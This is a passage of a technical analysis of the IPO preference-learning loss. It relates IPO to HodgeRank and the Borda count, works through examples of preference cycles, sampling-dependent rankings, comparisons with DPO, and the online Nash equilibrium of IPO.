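IPO's population loss is an instance of an older problem in ranking. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, start from a table of pairwise numbers, such as how strongly voters prefer one film to another. They look for one score per item such that the score differences come as close as possible to the table in weighted squared distance. The method is now known as HodgeRank. IPO solves the same problem with (P(y≻y') − ½)/β as the pairwise numbers and μ(y)·μ(y') as the weights. (Jiang and colleagues subtract scores in the opposite order, so their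 formulas have the opposite sign.)

The table of targets can be seen as a point in a space with one axis per pair of responses. The tables that some policy can match exactly form a flat subspace, and least squares projects the targets onto the nearest point in it. The residual is therefore perpendicular to the subspace, so the weighted residuals on each response's comparisons sum to zero. If the fit is too low for a response against some opponents, it is too high against others. Jiang and colleagues call such a residual cyclic. They show that it consists entirely of loops of three responses when the data include every pair, as they do under independent sampling with full coverage.

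Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case. Suppose each of three responses beats the next with probability ½ + a, and μ is uniform. Chen and colleagues use this matrix to study repeated rounds of training. In a single round, every response has a win rate of exactly ½, so all the scores are equal and the optimum is π_ref, whatever a and β are. With a = 0.49 and β = 0.1, each pair has a target of 4.9 nats, yet the policy doesn't move. Raters who tossed a coin for every comparison would produce the same optimum. IPO also doesn't balance the three options, as a game theorist might recommend, so if the reference policy gives rock 80%, the optimum does too.

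When all pairs carry equal weight, HodgeRank's score for an item is the average of its pairwise numbers. Jiang and colleagues point out that this ranks items by the Borda count, a voting rule in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. Under uniform μ, IPO's win rate is the Borda count expressed as a fraction. With another μ, the count is weighted, so beating a common response counts for more than beating a rare one.

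IPO therefore has the known weaknesses of the Borda count. For example, a response that beats every other in a majority vote can still come second. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the first of three responses to the second, 60% prefer it to the third, and 95% prefer the second to the third. The win rates under uniform μ are 0.567, 0.617 and 0.317. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, IPO assigns 60% probability to the second response and only 37% to the first. Jiang and colleagues compare the Borda count with Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters and always puts such a majority winner first. Kemeny's rule is computationally intractable for large sets, whereas the Borda count needs only averages.

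Another weakness of win rates is that they don't measure how much raters care. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. If 80% of users choose the other content, IPO with two responses, a uniform reference and β = 0.1 gives that content a probability of 95%, however much the grant matters to the remaining 20%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression on utilities converges to the average utility, but IPO applies its squared loss to picks, which don't record how strong a preference was. They also warn that this kind of aggregation can give raters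 a reason to misreport their preferences. Under IPO, for example, a rater could lower the probability of a strong rival to their favourite by voting for weak responses over it.

### The four responses, pair by pair

The table compares the expected-label targets with the differences at the optimum for the four responses under uniform μ, in nats at β = 0.1.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Expected-label target | h at the optimum | Residual |
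|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 99% | 4.9 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| B over C | 75% | 2.5 | −0.6 | 3.1 |
| C over A | 75% | 2.5 | −0.6 | 3.1 |
| D over A | 75% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| D over B | 75% | 2.5 | 3.1 | −0.6 |
| D over C | 75% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The residuals for each response sum to zero. For A, the fitted difference is 3.7 below its target against B, 3.1 above its target against C, and 0.6 above its target against D. Around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the targets sum to 9.9 nats, but the fitted differences must sum to zero.

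Three in four raters prefer B to C, but with a uniform reference, B gets a probability of 3.5% and C gets 6.4%. This happens because B almost always loses to A, while C usually beats A. If A is removed from the comparisons and μ is uniform over the other three responses, the win rates of B and C become 0.5 and 0.333, so B gets a higher probability than C. For two responses in a preference cycle, even the direction of the learned preference can depend on which other responses were in the pool.

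IPO ranks the three cyclic responses A, then C, then B, which contradicts two majority preferences. Any order must contradict at least one, but A, then B, then C contradicts only one.

Excluding pairs of identical responses, the loss at β = 0.1 starts at 25 and falls to 21.4 at the optimum. Of the 25, 15.8 is disagreement between raters about the same pair, 5.6 is cyclic, and a policy can fit only the remaining 3.6. This split follows the version of HodgeRank in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017), which, like IPO, works with individual votes of +1 and −1 instead of averages. That version also has a component for position bias, such as a habit of picking whichever response comes first. This component is the same in both orders of a pair, so it cancels out of the scores if both orders are equally common.

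Jiang and colleagues measure inconsistency by the cyclic share of the squared pairwise numbers, which is 5.6/(5.6 + 3.6), or 61%, in this example. They report 30% for six films from Netflix's rating data, where each pairwise number is the percentage of viewers who rated one film higher minus the percentage who rated it lower. This is IPO's target up to a constant factor. But the same table lists 115% for another way of forming the numbers, which is impossible for an exact projection because the residual can't be larger than the data, so the 30% is uncertain too. They recommend reporting the cyclic share alongside any ranking as a check on its reliability. An IPO loss curve doesn't provide this check because it combines cycles with ordinary disagreement, and separating the two takes several labels per pair.

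### A unanimous ranking of three

Azar and colleagues also tested the method on a small dataset of three comparisons: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. The policy was a softmax over three logits. They trained it for 18,000 steps using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always giving a, whatever the regularisation coefficient. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when regularisation was strong. The confidence intervals were narrow enough to be hard to see in the plots.

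With one unanimous label per pair and equal weights, the win rates of a, b and c are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. The fitted differences in the exact IPO solution are therefore 1/(3β) between neighbours and 2/(3β) between a and c. The target margin for all three recorded comparisons is 1/(2β), so two of the fitted differences fall short of it and one exceeds it. At β = 0.1, the differences are 3.3, 3.3 and 6.7 nats against a margin of 5, and the probabilities of a, b and c are 96.4%, 3.4% and 0.1%. At β = 1, the probabilities are 44.8%, 32.1% and 23.0%.

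The regression leaves a residual here even though the three labels agree on a ranking. The two margins between neighbours are 5 each, so the margin from end to end should be 10, but the recorded margin is also 5. Jiang and colleagues distinguish this kind of inconsistency, in the sizes of the margins, from a true cycle in the order of preference.

The effect gets stronger in longer rankings. If raters unanimously agree on the order of n responses and μ is uniform, the log-ratios of neighbouring responses to the reference differ by 1/(nβ). With a hundred responses and β = 0.1, that is 0.1 nats, or 2% of the full margin. Although every rater prefers the better of two neighbours, the policy increases its probability relative to the other by only about 10% compared with the reference. This is correct for a method that maximises win rate, since swapping one response for its neighbour changes the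 win rate by one percentage point, but it would surprise anyone who expects unanimous labels to produce the full margin.

The experiment uses one prompt and three possible responses. It checks the algebra but provides little evidence about language models. Sampling each pair once could also have produced a cycle, a case the paper sets aside. In that case, IPO and DPO would both have returned π_ref, because each response would have had one win and one loss.

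### What DPO does with the four responses

Azar and colleagues also ran both methods on the four-response matrix. They report that at β = 0.1 IPO picks D as the best response while DPO picks A, and they attribute DPO's choice to A's 99% record against B. The IPO result matches the exact solution, but the DPO result can't be the exact population optimum under uniform sampling.

To see why, write r(y) = β·s(y) for the reward implied by DPO's policy. With pairs drawn uniformly, the slope of DPO's expected loss in r(y) is zero when

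Σ σ(r(y) − r(y')) = Σ P(y≻y'), summing over all y'.

The right-hand side is y's expected number of wins when compared once with every response, counting the comparison with itself as half a win. The left-hand side is the number the Bradley-Terry model predicts. At the optimum, the rewards therefore reproduce each response's total expected wins, although the predictions for individual pairs may be wrong. The sum Σ σ(x − r(y')) is the same increasing function of x for every response, so a response with more total wins must have a higher reward. The totals are 2.75 for D, 1.99 for A, 1.75 for C and 1.51 for B, so DPO ranks all four in the same order as IPO.

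Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this ranking result for reward models fitted to uniformly sampled comparisons. It extends to DPO through Azar and colleagues' Proposition 4, which shows that DPO's optimum is the reward tilt for the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward whenever a best fit exists, even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. A best fit exists here because no preference in the matrix is unanimous. By the same argument, DPO ranks responses by P(y≻μ) when μ is non-uniform, so DPO and IPO always agree on the order of the log-ratios under independent sampling.

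Solving the equations numerically gives A, C and B rewards that are 0.85, 1.11 and 1.37 lower than D's. At β = 0.1, these gaps become 8.5, 11.1 and 13.7 nats, and D gets 99.98% of the probability.

Stopping early probably doesn't explain the reported result, because DPO's first gradient already raises D's logit and slightly lowers A's. The paper's general objective with log-odds also favours D, whose average log-odds are 0.82 compared with 0.60 for A, even though this objective gives extra weight to lopsided results like A's 99%. A small or uneven sample, with too many comparisons of A against B, could produce the reported order.

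This example supports the paper's broader claim that DPO moves much further from the reference than IPO at the same β. DPO's exact optimum gives D a probability of 99.98%, and IPO's gives it 78.3%.

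## How does the choice of compared pairs change the answer?

The win-rate tilt depends on μ, so two datasets labelled by the same raters can lead IPO to different policies. Under independent sampling, the log-ratio difference at the optimum is

h(y,y') = Σ μ(k)·[P(y≻k) − P(y'≻k)] / β, summing over all opponents k.

If y does at least as well as y' against every opponent, μ affects only the size of h. If y does better against some opponents and worse against others, μ can also change the sign of h.

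### The same raters, a different favourite

In the earlier example of a majority winner that comes second, 60% of raters prefer the first response to each of the other two, and 95% prefer the second to the third. With these numbers, the formula becomes

h(first, second) = (0.1 − 0.45·μ(third)) / β.

The first response comes out ahead only if the third makes up less than two-ninths (about 22%) of μ. The table uses a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, and lists the three responses in order.

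| μ | Win rates | Probabilities at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.555, 0.500, 0.253 | 61.5%, 35.5%, 3.0% |
| Uniform | 0.567, 0.617, 0.317 | 36.6%, 60.4%, 3.0% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.580, 0.750, 0.390 | 15.1%, 82.6%, 2.3% |

The raters have the same opinions in all three rows. The second response does better when the pool is full of bad answers because it beats them more reliably. Adding a weak model's output to the comparisons can therefore change which good answer IPO favours.

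Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed μ, there are preferences under which a response that beats every other in a majority vote doesn't get the highest probability. A variant of the example shows why. Let the first response beat each rival with probability ½ + ε, and let the second always beat the third. Then h(first, second) = (ε − μ(third)/2)/β, which is negative for small enough ε unless μ never produces the third response.

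The result changes if μ can depend on the preferences. If nearly all of μ is on the majority winner, the winner has a win rate of about ½ because it is mostly compared with itself, and every other response has a lower win rate because it is mostly compared with the winner. This requires knowing the winner in advance, and Chen and colleagues leave estimating a suitable μ from data to future work. They point out that sampling from a good model already moves μ toward a suitable choice.

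Getting the whole order right is harder. Suppose raters compare four responses and prefer A to B with probability 0.6, A to C with 0.8, A to D with 0.6, B to C with 0.9, B to D with 0.7, and C to D with 0.6. Majorities then rank them A, B, C, D. IPO ranks A above B only if the combined probability of C and D under μ is less than 1/2, and it ranks C above D only if that probability is more than 2/3. Both conditions can't hold at once, so no μ makes IPO reproduce the majority order.

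Something similar can happen between whole models. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, trained a two-billion-parameter model with several algorithms, including Nash-MD and MPO, and used a fixed preference model as the judge. Against the reference policy, the best Nash-MD checkpoints won about 73% of comparisons and the best MPO checkpoints won 70% to 72%. But MPO won 51% to 54% of its comparisons with Nash-MD. The differences are small, but they suggest that which model counts as better can depend on the opponent.

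### When the order is safe but the gaps are not

Some preferences rank responses in the same order under every μ. Chen and colleagues call a ranking strongly transitive if, for any three responses listed from best to worst, the first beats the third at least as often as it beats the second and at least as often as the second beats the third. A better response then does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, so no weighting of opponents can reverse their order. Preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model always have this property.

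The gaps still depend on μ. For three responses with Bradley-Terry rewards of 2 (top), 1 (middle) and 0 (bottom), IPO under uniform μ separates both neighbouring pairs by 0.204/β. If μ is 60% top, 30% middle and 10% bottom, the gap between top and middle grows to 0.223/β and the gap between middle and bottom shrinks to 0.182/β.

This is because a win probability responds most to reward when the opponent is close in quality. Against the top response, the win probabilities of the top and middle responses differ by 0.231. Against the bottom response, which both usually beat, they differ by only 0.150.

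Chen and colleagues give a general condition for the first effect. It uses the advantage of y over y' against each opponent, listed from the best opponent to the worst. If the average over the first m opponents is at least the overall average for every m, then shifting μ towards better responses widens the gap between y and y', provided the change in μ never increases from one response to the next one down. For top against middle, the advantages are 0.231, 0.231 and 0.150, which satisfy the condition. For middle against bottom, they are 0.150, 0.231 and 0.231, which do not.

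They also describe a case meant to resemble language models, with a few good responses and a long tail of bad ones whose rewards are at least δ lower. If 1% of possible responses are good and δ is 6, the condition holds for any two good responses whose rewards differ by about 0.1 or more. Sampling from a better model would then make IPO distinguish more sharply between good responses, but it would also make the output less varied.

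### Pairs that raters don't draw independently

Many datasets choose the second response of a pair with the first in mind. Let w(y,y') be the share of comparisons between y and y', in either order. The expected loss is then a sum of squared misses with weights w, provided that the selection of pairs doesn't depend on their labels. (Dropping tied pairs violates this and needs separate treatment.) The normal equations become

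Σ w(y,y')·[ s(y) − s(y') − (P(y≻y') − ½)/β ] = 0, summing over all y' other than y.

In matrix form, these equations are L·s = d/β, where d(y) = Σ w(y,y')·(P(y≻y') − ½) and L has each response's total comparison weight on the diagonal and −w(y,y') elsewhere. L is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, which has a point for each response and a line between every pair that raters compare. Jiang and colleagues use the same system to rank items when many comparisons are missing.

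Solving one equation for s(y) makes it easier to read:

s(y) = weighted average of [ s(y') + (P(y≻y') − ½)/β ] over the opponents of y.

A response's log-ratio depends on its win rate and on the strength of the responses it is compared with. Under independent sampling, every response is compared against the same distribution of responses, so only the win rate matters.

The table shows log-ratio differences, in units of 1/β, for rewards 2, 1 and 0 under four ways of choosing pairs.

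| Pairs in the data, equally weighted | Top − middle | Middle − bottom | Top − bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.408 |
| Neighbours only | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.462 |
| Top against each of the others | 0.231 | 0.150 | 0.381 |
| Bottom against each of the others | 0.150 | 0.231 | 0.381 |

In the last three rows, the graph of compared pairs has no loops, so the policy can meet every expected-label target exactly. The target is σ(1) − ½ = 0.231 for neighbours and σ(2) − ½ = 0.381 for top against bottom. With all three pairs, the two neighbouring targets sum to 0.462 rather than 0.381, and least squares spreads the 0.081 discrepancy evenly over the three pairs. DPO would give neighbours a gap of 1/β in every row, because the neighbouring reward differences sum to the difference between top and bottom.

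Without independence, IPO can even reverse the order of Bradley-Terry rewards. Suppose four responses have rewards 0, 2, 4 and 10, and raters compare 0 with 2, 2 with 4, and 0 with 10. The response with reward 4 ends 0.76/β above the worst one, because two targets of 0.38/β add up along the chain. The response with reward 10 ends only 0.50/β above the worst one, the most a single comparison can contribute. IPO therefore raises the response with reward 4 more than the one with reward 10, although 99.8% of raters would prefer the latter. A dataset that compares its strongest answers only with a weak baseline has this structure.

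Missing pairs can also hide disagreement. If raters in the earlier cycle compare only A with B and B with C, then at β = 0.1 the policy meets both targets and places A 7.4 nats above C, although most raters prefer C to A. The fit leaves no cyclic residual that would reveal the conflict. Jiang and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which every triangle of three compared items is consistent but a loop of six items is not.

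### One model against another, and the best of n

A common design takes one response from model A and the other from model B. Assume that the two models never produce the same response, and write μ_A and μ_B for their distributions. The normal equations then give, for a response y from A,

s(y) = E_B[s] + (P(y≻μ_B) − ½)/β,

where E_B[s] is the average log-ratio of B's responses. The equation for B's responses is the same with the letters exchanged.

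On average, the log-ratios of A's responses end up above those of B's by (P(μ_A≻μ_B) − ½)/β. This average gap would be the same if the pairs were drawn independently from an equal mixture of A and B. The choice of pairs matters within each model, because comparing only A with B ranks each response only by how it does against the other model. Suppose B always gives the same answer, A gives two answers equally often, and each of these beats B's answer 80% of the time. IPO gives A's two answers the same log-ratio, even if 90% of raters prefer one to the other. In that case, independent draws from the mixture would separate them by 0.2/β, or 2 nats at β = 0.1.

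Another design is to draw n responses from one model, select the best with a scoring model, and pair it with a random one of the rest. For n = 2 this is equivalent to independent sampling, since the pair consists of the two draws and their order doesn't affect IPO. Larger n puts more weight on comparisons with the top response. If responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0 are drawn uniformly and the scoring model ranks them correctly, the gaps between neighbours are 0.214/β and 0.184/β at n = 4. At n = 16 they are 0.231/β and 0.150/β, as if raters compared only the top response with the others.

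This becomes a problem when the winner is much better than the other responses. Two responses with rewards 1 and 0 would differ by 0.231/β if raters compared them directly. If raters instead compare each only with a response of reward 5, they differ by 0.011/β, because both almost always lose. If the scoring model also supplies the labels, the difference disappears, and both end 1/(2β) below the winner.

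### Responses with no comparisons between them

The normal equations determine the policy only if the comparison graph is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every pair of responses. In the earlier counterexample from Azar and colleagues, μ never produces one of the responses, so no comparison links it to the others and the loss does not determine its probability.

With general pairs, IPO can leave the probabilities of responses undetermined even when raters have seen those responses many times. If a dataset compares model A's responses with one another and model B's with one another, but never across the two models, IPO determines the probability ratios within each group but not how probability is split between the groups. With one logit per response, gradient descent keeps each group's average logit at its initial value. Comparisons across the groups remove the ambiguity,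 and any positive weight on them in the population loss is enough.

Azar and colleagues also include an experiment with an unobserved response in their main text. As printed, its dataset has one comparison in which a beats b, one in which b beats a, and none involving c. They report that IPO lowers c's probability gradually, depending on the regularisation, while DPO ignores the reference policy. These results can't come from that dataset, because both losses are smallest when a and b keep their reference ratio, and neither depends on c's logit. The reported results probably come from a dataset in which c lost a comparison.

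### Separating the pairs from the opponent

Ordinary IPO uses the same draws for two purposes. They decide which log-ratio differences the loss measures, and they supply the opponents that define the win rates. Zhou and colleagues separate the two in a generalised IPO loss. A distribution ρ supplies the pair (y,y'), a distribution μ supplies an opponent, and the loss is the average over ρ of

( h(y,y') − [P(y≻μ) − P(y'≻μ)]/β )².

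When ρ draws both responses independently from μ, this is the win-rate loss from which Azar and colleagues derived IPO. For any other ρ, the target is still a difference of scores, so a policy can match it on every pair at once. The errors are then all zero, so their weights don't matter. In the example with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the generalised loss with uniform μ gives gaps of 0.204/β whether we compare all pairs or only neighbours.

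This holds only if ρ connects all the responses that π_ref can produce; otherwise the ambiguity returns. Both distributions must also be independent of the policy's parameters, or at least be held fixed when computing the gradient.

The win rates are unknown, so the practical version estimates them. For each pair, Zhou and colleagues draw a third response y'' from μ and obtain two labels, one for y against y'' and one for y' against y''. The target is the first label minus the second, divided by β, so it is −1/β, 0 or 1/β. For a given pair, the mean of the label difference is exactly the win-rate difference, and the proof doesn't depend on the symmetry between y and y' that ordinary IPO requires.

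This approach requires more labelling because each training example needs three responses and two judgements, which an existing dataset of isolated pairs doesn't contain. The target is also noisier. For evenly matched responses and independent raters, its variance is 1/(2β²), twice that of the ordinary label.

Horwitz and colleagues say that, under the generalised loss, ρ shapes the update and μ sets the equilibrium. That is right for a connected ρ, but it doesn't hold for the usual loss on binary labels, where changing the pairs moved the gap from 0.204/β to 0.231/β. Under the generalised loss, ρ does affect the speed of training. If pairs are uniform over n responses, gradient descent on the logits closes every score difference at the same rate. Uniform sampling over all possible texts would produce mostly nonsense, so Zhou and colleagues approximate it by sampling from the current model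 at a high temperature, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each step. This approximation can slow training, but it doesn't move the optimum if the samples still connect the responses.

### When the model supplies its own opponents

So far μ has stayed fixed during training. In the online IPO of Calandriello and colleagues, the model being trained generates both responses of each pair, and a preference model labels them. The gradient ignores the fact that changing the policy also changes the samples. Since each step is an ordinary IPO step with μ equal to the current policy, training can come to rest only at a policy with

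π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y≻π)/β).

This online condition resembles the win-rate tilt but has π on both sides, so one has to solve it for the policy. The data distribution no longer appears in it, whereas the offline optimum is an explicit formula in μ.

Calandriello and colleagues identify the solution as the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. Each player's payoff is its win rate against the other, minus β times its divergence from π_ref, plus β times the other player's divergence from π_ref. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The best policy against a fixed opponent is the win-rate tilt with that opponent as μ, so a policy that satisfies the equation is the best response to itself. They call this policy the minimiser of the online loss, but it is more precisely a stationary point, because the loss changes with the policy.

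The online and offline answers can differ a lot. In the example where the majority winner (the first response) comes second under uniform μ, it comes first at the online equilibrium, again with a uniform reference and β = 0.1. The first response has probability 63.6%, the second 30.5% and the third 5.9%. The model rarely produces the third response, so beating it counts for little. At β = 1, however, the equilibrium stays close to uniform. The third response has probability 27.5%, and the second is still slightly ahead of the first.

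Rock-paper-scissors shows the contrast more clearly. Suppose the usual winner of each pairing wins with probability 0.99, and the reference policy gives rock 80% and the others 10% each. Offline IPO with uniform μ returns the reference policy. At the online equilibrium for β = 0.1, rock has 39%, paper 42% and scissors 19%, because paper wins more often against an opponent that mostly plays rock.

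Calandriello and colleagues also propose IPO-MD, which samples from a mixture of the current and reference policies, formed by averaging their log-probabilities. In a summarisation experiment with a 770-million-parameter model, judged by Google's PaLM 2, online IPO's summaries beat online DPO's 61% of the time and standard reinforcement learning's 79% of the time. The results for online IPO and IPO-MD were too close to rank them. The experiment supports online IPO as a training method, but it doesn't measure how close the model came to the equilibrium.

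Getting to the equilibrium isn't automatic. Chen and colleagues study repeated rounds, each of which trains to the exact IPO optimum on new data. A share λ of the sampling distribution comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed source. The reference policy for the next round is proportional to π^α·π_ref^(1−α), where π is the current policy, so α = 0 keeps the original reference and α = 1 replaces it every round. In this report's notation for β, the rounds converge to a single policy from any starting point if

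α + λ·‖P − ½‖ / (2β) < 1,

where ‖P − ½‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix of preferences minus one half can stretch a vector. In rock-paper-scissors with win probability ½ + a and uniform starting distributions, the policy oscillates without settling if

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

With a = 0.49, a fixed reference and sampling entirely from the current model, the rounds oscillate for β below 0.28, and the theorem guarantees convergence for β above 0.42. The common setting of β = 0.1 is well inside the unstable range. The rounds overshoot because each one moves all the way to the best response against the previous policy. Horwitz and colleagues warn that online IPO with ordinary gradient steps can cycle too. In this example, however, a linear approximation near the equilibrium shows that the policy converges if each update moves its logits less than about 22% of the way to the best response.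 Zhou and colleagues use a look-ahead step, which evaluates the opponent after a trial update, and prove convergence for any preferences if the steps are small enough.

When preferences have a clear order, repeated rounds tend towards concentration instead. Chen and colleagues show that with strongly transitive preferences, α = 1 eventually puts all probability on the top response, provided that neighbouring responses differ against at least one opponent. For α below 1, substituting the mixed reference into the fixed-point condition gives

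π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp( P(y≻μ) / (β(1 − α)) ),

where μ is the sampling mixture at the fixed point. Partly refreshing the reference therefore has the same effect on the fixed point as lowering β. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.9, the effective coefficient is 0.01.

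## When does the fixed point match the distribution one meant to train?

If one meant to train the win-rate tilt, the fixed point matches it for almost any rater preferences, provided the data and the model meet certain conditions. For the reward tilt, the match is exact in general only when raters' choices follow a particular formula, which Bradley-Terry raters' choices do not.

### Conditions for the win-rate tilt

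With unlimited data, IPO converges to the win-rate tilt if four conditions hold together.

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same μ | A response's score also depends on how strong its opponents were |
| μ can produce every response that π_ref can produce | The loss leaves the probabilities of unseen responses undetermined |
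| P(y≻y') and P(y'≻y) sum to one | The score becomes half the difference between win rate and loss rate |
| The model can represent the win-rate tilt | Training gives the nearest fit in squared error, which may not be the best available policy under IPO's objective |

None of these conditions mentions a reward, so they can hold even when preferences are cyclic.

The conditions are sufficient, but not all are necessary. With two responses, for instance, any way of choosing pairs gives the same fixed point. Discarding pairs of identical responses doesn't change the fixed point either. But redrawing only the second response until it differs from the first can change it, because this gives extra weight to pairs that contain a frequently drawn response, so the draws are no longer independent.

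### What a win rate does to a reward

Now suppose that the Bradley-Terry model holds with reward r. The win rate is then

P(y≻μ) = Σ μ(k)·σ(r(y) − r(k)), summing over all opponents k.

A higher reward still means a higher win rate, but an extra unit of reward adds at most 0.25 to the win rate, and far less if the response already beats almost everything in μ. This is because the slope of σ falls from 0.25 at a reward difference of 0 to 0.20 at a difference of 1 and 0.018 at a difference of 4. IPO's log-ratio difference between a better and a worse response is therefore never larger than their reward difference divided by 4β.

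Without a KL penalty, the compression would make no difference. Zhang and Ranganath show that under the Bradley-Terry model, maximising any strictly increasing function of the preference probability has the same solution, whichever opponent one chooses. The best policy always gives the highest-reward response. If a penalty or constraint prevents this, the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order.

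*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) illustrates this with three responses whose rewards are 0, 2.20 and 0.69. The second response is the best, but the allowed policies exclude always giving it. The allowed policy with the highest expected reward gives the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, for an average of 0.73. Always giving the third response earns only 0.69, yet it wins 50.5% of comparisons with that mixture. Maximizing expected reward and maximizing win rate therefore lead to different policies here, even though the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly.

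### The exact match: a linear link

The function that turns a reward difference into a preference probability is called the link. In the Bradley-Terry model it is σ. Suppose instead that it is a straight line:

P(y≻y') = ½ + c·(r(y) − r(y')).

Averaging over opponents gives P(y≻μ) = ½ + c·(r(y) − E_μ[r]), and subtracting the same expression for y' gives

h(y,y') = c·(r(y) − r(y')) / β.

This is the reward tilt with coefficient β/c, and it no longer depends on the distribution μ. The expected-label targets are now differences of scores, so a policy can meet all of them at once. Any connected set of pairs therefore leads to the same result, and independent sampling is no longer necessary.

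The straight line is also the only link that works for every μ. When nearly all of μ is on y', the difference in win rates approaches P(y≻y') − ½, which must equal c·(r(y) − r(y')) for IPO to give a reward tilt. With other links, symmetry can still produce a match for a particular μ. In the earlier example with rewards 2, 1 and 0 and a uniform μ, both neighbouring gaps were 0.204/β, so IPO's optimum is exactly the reward tilt with coefficient 4.9β. A μ that makes these gaps unequal breaks the match.

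Raters would have a linear link if they misjudged each reward difference by a random error distributed uniformly between −1/(2c) and 1/(2c). The formula can hold only if no two rewards differ by more than 1/(2c), because a larger difference would give probabilities above one or below zero.

With binary labels, one can't avoid the restriction by regressing on log-odds, which equal the reward difference under the Bradley-Terry model. The log-odds of a single pick are plus or minus infinity, and a squared loss recovers only the mean of the labels.

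### The approximate match: small reward gaps

Near zero, σ(t) is close to ½ + t/4, a straight line with c = ¼. So when all rewards are close together, IPO at β resembles the reward tilt at 4β, just as it resembled DPO at 4β on a single near-even pair.

How close is close enough? Let R be the largest reward difference between any two responses. The slope of σ over the relevant range lies between its value at R and ¼. So each of IPO's log-ratio differences is at most equal to the corresponding difference in the reward tilt at 4β, and at least the following share of it:

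| Largest reward difference R | Most lopsided preference | Guaranteed share of the reward tilt's difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62–38 | 94% |
| 1 | 73–27 | 79% |
| 2 | 88–12 | 42% |
| 4 | 98–2 | 7% |

These are worst cases, and the approximation is better for a typical pair. But it is reliable only if raters disagree substantially about every pair, including the best response against the worst, which rules out a pool that contains both excellent answers and gibberish.

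### Rewards 0, 1 and 4

Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 4, μ and the reference policy are both uniform, and β = 0.25. Following the rule of four, we compare IPO with the reward tilt at coefficient 1. The win rates are 0.262, 0.426 and 0.812. Dividing them by β, exponentiating and normalising gives the first row of the table.

| Policy | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
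| IPO, β = 0.25 | 8.4% | 16.2% | 75.5% |
| Reward tilt, coefficient 1 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% |
| Reward tilt, coefficient 1.88 | 9.0% | 15.3% | 75.7% |
| IPO, β = 0.131 | 1.4% | 4.9% | 93.6% |

The first two rows differ widely. Under IPO, the response with reward 0 is almost five times as likely as under the reward tilt.

Much of this is a difference in strength, which changing the coefficient can remove. The policies in the first and third rows have the same KL divergence from the reference, 0.38 nats, and the same expected reward to two decimals, 3.18. The difference in proportions remains whatever the coefficient. The step in reward from 1 to 4 is three times the step from 0 to 1, but in IPO's log-ratios it is only 2.4 times as large. This matters little in this example, and someone who tuned β by looking at the output would barely notice which tilt they had.

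Retuning β helps much less when μ is far from the responses of interest, as when a model has improved far beyond the source of its comparison data. Suppose nearly all of μ has reward 0, and consider two better responses with rewards 4 and 8. The reward tilt separates 0 from 4 and 4 from 8 by the same amount. IPO separates the first pair by 0.482/β and the second by only 0.018/β, because both better responses already beat almost all responses from μ. Lowering β enlarges both gaps but leaves the first 27 times as large as the second.

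### The ceiling

Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, no two log-ratios at the win-rate tilt can differ by more than 1/β.

A sharper bound follows from the fact that a response counts as beating itself half the time. The win rate of y is at most 1 − μ(y)/2, and the win rate of y' is at least μ(y')/2, so

h(y,y') ≤ [1 − (μ(y) + μ(y'))/2] / β.

If y and y' are the only responses, their probabilities under μ sum to one and the bound is 1/(2β), the familiar margin. If both are rare, the bound approaches 1/β. Reaching the bound would require y to beat every other response in the pool and y' to lose to every other response.

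The reward tilt has no such limit. In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 4, raising the best response's reward from 4 to 10 increases its probability from 75.5% to 77.9% under IPO, and from 93.6% to 99.98% under the reward tilt at coefficient 1.

The bounded score also limits how far the policy can move from the reference. If μ is the reference policy, the reference wins half its comparisons against μ, so training can raise the win rate by at most 1/2. The optimum scores at least as well on the objective as the reference does, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1.

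These limits apply to the win-rate tilt, but not to every policy that IPO's loss can produce. Suppose all raters agree on the order of four responses, but the data include only comparisons between neighbours. The gap between each pair of neighbours is then 1/(2β), so the best and worst responses end up 1.5/β apart.

### Is the mismatch a defect?

Azar and colleagues designed IPO to keep the score bounded. The bound keeps the KL penalty effective even when labels are unanimous. It also avoids the heavy weight that log-odds give to small increases in preference probability near certainty, which they consider possibly undesirable. They suggest that the penalty often stays effective in standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which aims at the reward tilt, because in practice the reward model underfits unanimous labels and its rewards stay moderate. On this account, DPO loses that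 restraint because it skips the reward model.

The win rate also needs no theory of how raters choose.

IPO also flattens large differences in quality. By symmetry with the example above, if nearly all of μ has reward 0, responses with rewards −4 and −8 differ by only 0.018/β, or 0.18 nats at β = 0.1. Training therefore suppresses the response with reward −8 barely more than the one with reward −4. The scores also depend on the comparison set.

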